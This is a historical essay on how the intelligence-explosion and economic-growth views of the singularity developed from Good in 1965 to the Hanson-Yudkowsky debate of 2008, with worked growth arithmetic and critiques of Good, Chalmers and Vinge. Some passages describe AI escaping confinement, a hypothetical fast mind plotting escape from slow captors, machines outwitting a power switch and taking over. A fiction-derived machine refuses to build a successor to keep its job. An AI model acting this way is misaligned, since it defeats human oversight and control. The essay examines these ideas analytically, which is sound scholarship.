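# Origins of the intelligence-explosion and economic-growth views of the singularity, 1965 to 2008

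## Background: two pictures of sudden technological change

The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity are ideas about what might happen once machines can do the work of human minds. The people who took these ideas seriously between 1965 and 2008 mostly agreed that the change would be sudden and very large. They disagreed about whether it would begin inside one machine or spread through the whole economy.

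In the one-machine view, a program improves its own design, uses the better design to improve itself again, and within days or months far surpasses the rest of the world. This view goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 wrote of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. In the economic view, the new machines spread roughly as farming and industry did, through many firms and countries that buy, sell and copy from one another, so growth speeds up widely even if some gain far more than others. Writers on both sides use the word "singularity", which has at least three meanings: superhuman intelligence, very fast change, and a limit past which nobody can predict events.

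In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the two views in a long series of blog posts, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. On 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that he thought they agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, would more likely than not arrive within a century, and might come either from hand-written code or from emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky answered that the underlying idea was Good's. Hanson replied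 that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with what growth economists expect of an argument, and asked for the best one.

### Three shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve, so it helps to have the candidates in hand with small numbers attached.

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so no date on its curve is special. A quantity that grows at a steady 1% a year doubles about every 69 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.01), however large it gets. Starting from 1, it reaches about 2.7 after a century.

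A sum of exponentials behaves differently, even though each part grows at a constant rate. Take an economy of size 1 with two sectors. Nearly all of it, 0.999, grows at 1% a year, and the remaining 0.001 grows at 10%. After fifty years the small sector is still only 0.15 out of a total of 1.80, and an economist might reasonably leave it out. It overtakes the large sector in year 77. From then on, the total gets closer and closer to doubling every seven years. But its growth rate never exceeds 10%, and the total stays finite at every date.

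In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the size already reached. The simplest case is

dY/dt = 0.01 Y², with Y = 1 at the start.

Divide both sides by Y and the growth rate turns out to be 0.01 Y, which is 1% a year when Y is 1, 2% when Y is 2, and 10% when Y is 10. To solve the equation, rewrite it as dY/Y² = 0.01 dt and integrate, which gives 1 − 1/Y = 0.01 t, or

Y = 100/(100 − t).

Y reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 halfway through year 88. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to 100, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100, when the formula gives infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that Y becomes infinite in a finite time with any power above 1, not only the square. Replacing the square in the equation above with a power of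 1.1 delays the infinity to year 1,000.

| Year | Exponential (1% a year) | Sum of exponentials (0.999 at 1%, 0.001 at 10%) | Hyperbolic (dY/dt = 0.01 Y²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 3.92 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 22.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 24.7 | infinite |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart for ninety years. A historian in year 90 with rough estimates of past output could fit either curve, and the two would give very different forecasts for the following decade. Anyone forecasting from a long historical series faces this problem, since the errors in estimates of output or population in antiquity are much larger than the gaps between those columns.

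The arithmetic also doesn't show where the growth takes place. In 2008, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's case as including the step that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, no matter how far behind it starts. This is the same process as the fast sector in the table overtaking the slow one, and no growth economist would dispute it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the fast-growing thousandth of the economy would be a single machine under one owner or a new industry spread among thousands of owners.

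### Von Neumann's remark and the doomsday of 2026

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as the hyperbola does in year 100. The earliest well-known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which together made it look as if "some essential singularity" lay ahead for humanity, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

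Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence, but it supports little. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. The sentence describes very fast change that ends in a break. It does not mention machine intelligence, even though von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of automata. In mathematics, an "essential" singularity is one near which a function takes almost every possible value, whereas the hyperbola goes to infinity. If Ulam meant the term strictly, the remark is closer to a limit on prediction than to unlimited growth, but it was more likely loose talk between friends. Ulam rates von Neumann highly as a forecaster of political events before and during the Second World War, but adds that he wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately afterwards.

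Two years after the memoir, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday*, which gave a quantitative model of a singularity in world population. Biologists usually assume that a crowded population grows more slowly per head because its members compete for food and space, so numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that this may not hold for creatures who can communicate, because they form coalitions, in effect acting as one player against nature, and a larger coalition may keep its members alive better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with population, which gives a hyperbola, and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

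The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. The fitted equation put world population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until population became infinite, in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The best-fitting power of the years left was 0.99, so the equation is very nearly the Y² one above. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards and found the first lone human living some 200 billion years ago, well before any estimate of the beginning of the universe. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had always kept up. As a remedy, they proposed roughly halving the birth rate.

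On this curve, each doubling takes roughly half the time remaining. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the curve's doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula predicts about 96 billion people for the beginning of 2025, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. But the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, finds that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and that the formula left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

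Johansen and Sornette note that the growth rate of world population had peaked around 1970, at 2.1% a year. They refitted the curve with data up to 1998 and added a series for world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that Hanson had passed on to them. Their preferred fits put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, but a simpler fit to population alone gave 2078. The date is a weak forecast because it moves by about 25 years with the fitting method. Johansen and Sornette interpret the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, which they think humanity may already have entered, and do not expect any quantity to become infinite.

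The loop behind the 1960 paper's date lasted better than the date itself. In that loop, more people make better technology, and better technology supports more people. It broke when people who could afford more children stopped having them. A loop with machines in place of people might not break at that point, because factories can make machines as fast as money allows.

### The Extropians

The same loop appears in the literature of the Extropians, the circle in which Hanson and Yudkowsky first encountered many of these ideas. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, explain that agriculture supported more people, and that with more brains at work, the next technology was found sooner. They define the singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. They distinguish this from the novelist Vernor Vinge's sense of the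 word, a horizon past which nobody can say anything useful. Their most common guess for when the singularity would begin was about 2035. This guess assumed exponential growth in computing power. In 1998 the computers that one engineer's salary could buy had about a 50,000th of a brain's raw power, and at one doubling every two years they would match it in some 32 years. They also report that important events in history bunch up towards the present in a way that fits a hyperbola better than an exponential, but warn that this could be a selection effect, because recent events may simply look more important.

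The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. They took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) dates their beginning to the late summer of 1988, when the philosopher Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991. By 1997, when the magazine moved to the web, it had several thousand subscribers. The Observer (1995) described the members as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

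Most Extropians, by Goertzel's account, wanted to abolish government or nearly abolish it. One of their five principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements can emerge from many people's separate choices without a planner. Their recommended reading included free-market works by Julian Simon and David Friedman alongside books by Eric Drexler on nanotechnology and Hans Moravec on robots. They were also interested in software whose parts would bid against one another for computer time. They therefore regularly discussed economics while also expecting thinking machines, and probably few other groups in the 1990s did both. Even among them, not everyone shared the interest in economics. Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that the social and economic consequences of his robots were largely irrelevant, because people were going to be left behind anyway.

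Hanson thought they were relevant. He wrote for the magazine about what would happen to society if uploads (another word for emulations) became possible, and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) named him chief among its thinkers. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, had given the circle its most contested idea. Hanson gathered thirteen comments on Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the magazine's web edition, and Vinge replied to them in detail (Chislenko 1998, *Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online*). Yudkowsky, the youngest of the three, was largely self-taught, but nobody needed a degree to join a mailing list. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the other members how institutes like theirs were founded and funded. A year later Goertzel was describing Yudkowsky's plan for a "seed AI", a modest program able to rewrite its own code to make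 itself smarter, and for an institute devoted to it. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More also counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the participants.

The one-machine picture, in which a single program outruns everybody else, was almost the opposite of the spontaneous order that Extropians favored, and some of the sharpest early criticism of it came from within their movement.

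These are the main texts on both sides, by date:

- **1965:** Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.
- **January 1983:** Vinge's opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, listed in Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".
- **March 1993:** Vinge's essay, for a symposium that NASA sponsored.
- **1994:** Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*, in *Extropy*.
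- **1996:** Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity*.
- **1998:** Hanson's first drafts of *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*; in November, the discussion of Vinge's essay in *Extropy Online*.
- **2001:** Yudkowsky, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **2006:** Bostrom, *What Is a Singleton?*
- **June 2008:** Hanson, *Economics of the Singularity*, and a first exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky.
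- **2008:** Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.
- **November and December 2008:** the main run of debate posts.

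## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked beside Alan Turing breaking German codes in the Second World War. His best-known paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument for an intelligence explosion follows two pages later and takes up only a few lines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, did not number the steps, but they come apart easily:

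1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

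Later writers often drop the proviso in step 5, though Vinge kept it when quoting the passage in *Technological Singularity*. The proviso is odd because a machine docile enough to give honest advice on how to control it is already largely under control, and advice from any other machine would be worthless.

Good thought that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date, because it concerns what would follow if the machine existed.

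Good answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

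### The rest of the paper

Most of the paper's fifty-odd pages are about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a single thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second and reduce activity in the rest of the cortex. Good added smaller, more tightly connected groups, which he called subassemblies. When fatigue breaks up an assembly, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, because thinking of one then activates part of the other. Good used this to explain how people recall things so quickly from a few clues.

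In Good's theory of meaning, a brain saves space by storing a proposition's meaning instead of every way to word it. If each proposition had a hundred wordings, storing them all separately would take a hundred times the space and 10,000 times as many links between propositions. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would also need to work with meanings, and that a large artificial neural network could learn them much as a child does, through reward and punishment. His design sketch has millions of units working in parallel, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters, with an ordinary computer attached for the more formal work.

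None of this supports step 4, because the brain theory is about how to build the first machine, and Good declined to guess what principles later machines would use.

Good used an estimate by an economist named Carter that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", but doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the expense. But Good also wrote that the machine's value might be negative, since it could make the human race redundant, and the calculation leaves out this possible loss of a megakeynes.

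### Earlier versions

The idea is older than the 1962 talks on which Good based the paper, though Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, dates it to those talks. Good's own references trace it to a book review he published in 1951, and Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already uses the word "explosion". The text is a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, mostly about the perceptron, an early neural network. On the last page, Good describes a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, designing a better one. In his account, machines then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people no longer need to work. He says that whether the result is "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race" depends on how the machines handle things, so the important task is to give them the aim of serving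 human beings.

In the lecture, Good also made an argument about speed that he left out in 1965. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good favored work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

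Good gave the third version of his argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one equal to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the human baby machine. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development" in science would follow, by which Good meant one far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. He guessed the date would be 1978.

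Machines leave human intelligence behind in Good's explosion, but no single machine or project outruns all the others in any of these texts. The 1959 lecture describes many machines at the end of the explosion. Good wanted there to be only one machine eventually, under United Nations control, but only because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet, perhaps by satellite link, and decide to join together. The argument for a local explosion, in which one project leaves the rest of the world behind, needs further premises that Good never supplied.

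### Where the argument has gaps

Step 1 compares the machine with one person, but a team would have built it. Suppose that 5,000 engineers spent ten years on the first machine, and that it can do the work of a hundred of them, making it far better at design than any one of them. It would still need 500 years to design an equally difficult successor alone. If it joined the 5,000 engineers instead, it would shorten the ten-year project by about ten weeks. So if "better" means better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, "even better machines" in step 3 does not follow from the definition.

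Good gave part of an answer in 1962. Machines could communicate directly and act as a single machine, whereas human committees rely on speech, which is slow. Fifty copies of the machine would match the 5,000 engineers in raw labor and would probably coordinate better. This repairs step 3, but the argument now depends partly on the cost of the copies and the factories needed to build them.

Step 4 has a larger gap. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, divides the kind of claim Good was making into three parts: some quantity grows, the growth accelerates, and the acceleration causes a break in human history. Steps 1 to 3 support at most the first part. A machine that can design a better successor may design one that is only slightly better, because the easy improvements have already been made. Or each successor may take longer to design. If every machine is 10% more intelligent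 than the last but also takes 10% longer to design, intelligence grows linearly. If the first design takes a year, a hundredfold gain would take about a thousand years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on an unstated premise about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

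Good's cost estimates are guesses about this premise. If ultraintelligence costs twice as much as a human-level mind, returns just above the human level are very steep. In a note to the 1962 essay, he gave a reason to expect this. Human brains may have stopped growing because a larger head would make people top-heavy, and neurons may already be as small as they can be without making their signals too noisy. Neither limit would apply to a machine. This is a fair reason to think machines could surpass people, but it doesn't show that each redesign would make the next one easier.

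The same note also considers the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organization, as businesses and countries can. Good thought there were better explanations of why people are not cleverer, and considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence could exceed the level of uninspired human work. An editor of the volume was more doubtful, and added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. In 1965 Good remarked that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some of them might be ultraintelligent. The whale comparison is a reason not to estimate design ability from the number of neurons alone.

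### Chalmers's reconstruction

The fullest attempt to state the missing premise came 45 years later, from a philosopher. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, and distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

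1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

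For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced intelligence. The second premise relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve once they work. Most computer programs are extendible, but human reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent, though emulations might help people find an extendible method.

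Good's argument is the case for premise 3. AI₁ is the first AI+ machine, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. The assumption is that if one system is more intelligent than another by at least δ, the best system it can design is also more intelligent, by at least δ, than the best the other can design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design AI₃, and enough steps of at least δ lead to AI++.

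Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial in the argument. He lists three ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If gains kept halving like this, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. With a steady 10% gain per generation, it would pass a hundred times that level in the 49th generation. The thesis has to hold only for the generations needed to reach AI++, and only for one kind of system that people can build.

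The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, steady 10% gains become equal additions, each a smaller percentage of the total than the last. Chalmers accepts that the argument will fail on some scales, and requires only that it succeed on one that fits ordinary judgments of who is more intelligent. He also shows that the argument can work without general intelligence. It is enough that some capacity, such as programming, increases the ability to create systems with more of that capacity, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. This condition is weaker than Good's definition, which requires the machine to be best at everything from the start.

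His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing of importance. This suggests that returns are steep at the human level. But the thesis is about what happens from one generation of designers to the next, and the example has no second generation because the computer was not a better designer than Turing. The gap in step 1 also remains. AI+ only has to surpass the most intelligent individual, whereas AI₁ has to surpass its creator, and a machine built by a large team could surpass every individual without surpassing the team.

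### Replies to Chalmers

*The Singularity: A Reply* is Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries in a journal symposium. Seven of the commentators rejected the singularity outright, but only three of those discussed his premises in detail. One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers answered that every step in the argument is at least δ by definition, so the steps cannot shrink below that size. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such steps will keep coming, which was McDermott's original worry. Chalmers also argued that even if machines could not get much cleverer than people, hundreds of very fast ones might do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. An explosion of that kind would come from speed and numbers and would not require ever better designs.

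Hanson found the conclusion too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without machines. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the distance from mouse to human. He saw little reason to expect culture to cover that distance within centuries either. The two were partly measuring different things, since Hanson included what whole societies can do. A society is already better at design than any single person, so step 1 of Good's argument proves less than it seems to.

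Other objections were less damaging. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful class. But mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class, so that class could have plenty of room for AI++. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centered on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

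The best test of the argument came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher in every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The wording follows Good's almost exactly, yet hardly anyone would believe the conclusion, because pupils' brains limit what even the best teaching can do. Chalmers thinks machine design may differ from teaching here. It may, but then the conclusion depends on facts about machine design that Good's argument does not mention. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the prospects for a full singularity may largely depend on it.

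He himself thinks the likeliest defeaters are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, or the machines may see that creating successors is not in their interest. The second possibility is the plot of the science fiction story that Good dismissed in 1965.

### Good's change of mind

Good kept returning to the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. According to the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in 1970 he proposed an association to study their implications and doubted that people could rely on switching off the power, because he thought the machine would outwit them.

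The evidence that Good later reversed his view is a short autobiographical note from 1998, when he was in his eighties and the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and longtime friend, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. Writing in the third person, Good recalled writing the 1965 paper's opening sentence during the Cold War and said that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that we were lemmings.

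Barrat was writing a book about the dangers of AI and had reason to emphasize the note, but the words are Good's own. Good expressed a suspicion in it and did not withdraw any of the five steps. He had allowed for extermination as early as 1959, but he had since changed his mind about which outcome was more likely. He had also changed his view of rivalry between nations. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle this competition by joining together, but he now thought it would make a takeover unstoppable.

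## Vinge's singularity and the claim that nobody can see past it

Unlike Good, Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could describe the world after an intelligence explosion. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University, and published the idea in a piece of about 900 words in *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the central passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole.

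As evidence, Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, said that writers in the genre could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This is a real difficulty for novelists but weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist needs characters readers can follow and a lot of everyday detail, whereas a forecaster may need only a growth rate. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, pointed out that people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", which would defeat any storyteller, while an economist might record "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

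### Four routes and a date

Vinge gave the idea its full form in the 1993 talk for NASA. Good's explosion starts with a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as one superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
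- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called making people smarter through networks and better interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought this was very likely a much easier route than AI, since human brains already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He reckoned that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

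Vinge also gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. But the routes are not independent. Vinge said that the first three depend on better computer hardware, and in notes added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003 he extended this, indirectly, to biology. If the hardware trend had a 50% chance of lasting long enough, and every route needed it, the 76% would fall to 38%.

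Vinge based his forecast on the same trend. In the abstract of the talk, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by March 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, so in the body of the talk Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

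Some of the estimates Vinge reported would put the singularity after 2030, the end of his window. He described a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992, where most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, it would close the smaller gap by about 2012 and the larger one by about 2058. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If the hardware matched the brain only in 2032, Moravec's latest date, the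 singularity would therefore come after 2030.

In 2003 Vinge still found the window reasonable, but he thought his essay had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organize it. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software then improves by the same fixed amount every two years. Doubling the effectiveness of software that runs on a million units of hardware power would take a trillion units. The law is hard to check, because Vinge had conceded in 1998 that he had no way of measuring the effectiveness of software. But it clearly describes how hardware power could grow exponentially without any runaway.

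Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence in his sense. As of December 2026, his wider window has four years left, and it looks much more plausible than it did for most of the time since he proposed it. AI systems now outdo most experts in parts of mathematics and programming. Nearly all of that progress has come from AI, and little from the approach he thought easier. Vinge never gave a test for the event, so people could still disagree in 2031 about whether he had been right.

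### A model that breaks down

Vinge based his claim that nobody can see past the singularity on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. One kind, the "weakly superhuman" mind, is a human-level mind that runs faster. Its speed alone might make it impossible to control. Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results. Vinge answered by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend five years planning an escape in what would seem to the captors like less than three minutes.

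But readers can imagine being that prisoner, so weak superhumanity does not make the future unimaginable. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from a human one in more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. He assumed it would not, and that people are in the dog's position relative to a strongly superhuman mind. This is also why he disagreed with Good about what the machines would be for. In *Technological Singularity* he credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway, but said such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

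Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". He made a stronger claim two years later in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*. The interviewer, Kelly (1995), described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge did not correct the description, and said he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". A reader could reasonably have concluded that Vinge believed both that something would become infinite and that nobody could know anything about what followed.

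In 1998, Vinge told his commentators that he did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He had meant it as a metaphor, taken from general relativity and ultimately from mathematics, for "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated one. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described it in mathematical terms as the loss of some regularity property.

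The absolute value of x is a simple example of a finite singularity. Its graph is a straight line down to zero, a sharp corner, and a straight line up again. The value stays finite at the corner, unlike the hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population, which becomes infinite at its singularity. But someone who knew only the left half of the graph and extended the line would predict −3 at x = 3, where the true value is 3.

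The same example shows the metaphor's limits. The straight-line model fails at the corner, yet anyone who knows the formula can predict the right half. The breakdown of current models is a good reason to distrust a long extrapolation, but it doesn't show that no other model would work. To get from "our models fail" to "completely unknowable", Vinge needed a further argument about minds.

### Thirty-four invitations

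In Hanson's experience, conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it critically, so he decided to organize a discussion of Vinge's version alone. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) names the 34 people he invited to write comments. Thirteen people contributed, including Hanson. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were invited but did not contribute.

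Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list that August how the discussion would work, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Commentators could write up to 1,500 words each, Vinge would reply, and two weeks of open discussion would follow on the list. The discussion ran from 6 to 20 September. Eight of the comments appeared again in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, a chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

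Vinge noticed that few of the thirteen doubted that machines could ever equal a human mind, unlike most people he had talked to before. Hanson and Max More questioned whether progress would be as fast as Vinge expected once machines did, but the most common complaint was about his claim that nobody can see past the singularity.

### Goldfish, insects and the laws of physics

Bostrom began by separating three things that people meant by "the singularity". *Verticality* is extremely fast technological progress. *Superintelligence* is the creation of minds well beyond the human level. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people do not know, and cannot find out, what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether Vinge would say, if the first two came true but Unpredictability proved false, that there had been no singularity or that he had misdescribed it. Bostrom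 admitted that this is a question about words, but the three claims need different evidence. For instance, a growth rate could support Verticality but would not show whether people can understand posthuman minds.

Bostrom was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two claims did. He also pointed out that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, because no present action would have foreseeable consequences after the singularity. But Vinge had written in 1993 that people were the initiators and could set the starting conditions so that events turned out less harmfully, which makes sense only if some starting conditions predictably lead to better results than others.

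Bostrom then predicted that superintelligent beings would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, he thought some of their behavior should be predictable through economic reasoning. Since people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would determine what it did with its power. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis": the future has a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies some plausible set of values.

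The track hypothesis depends on the builders getting the values they intended, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could prevent this. He also acknowledged that people might know which values had prevailed and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would best satisfy those values, or what living in that world would feel like. In that last respect, he thought posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, though people could still predict much of what posthumans did.

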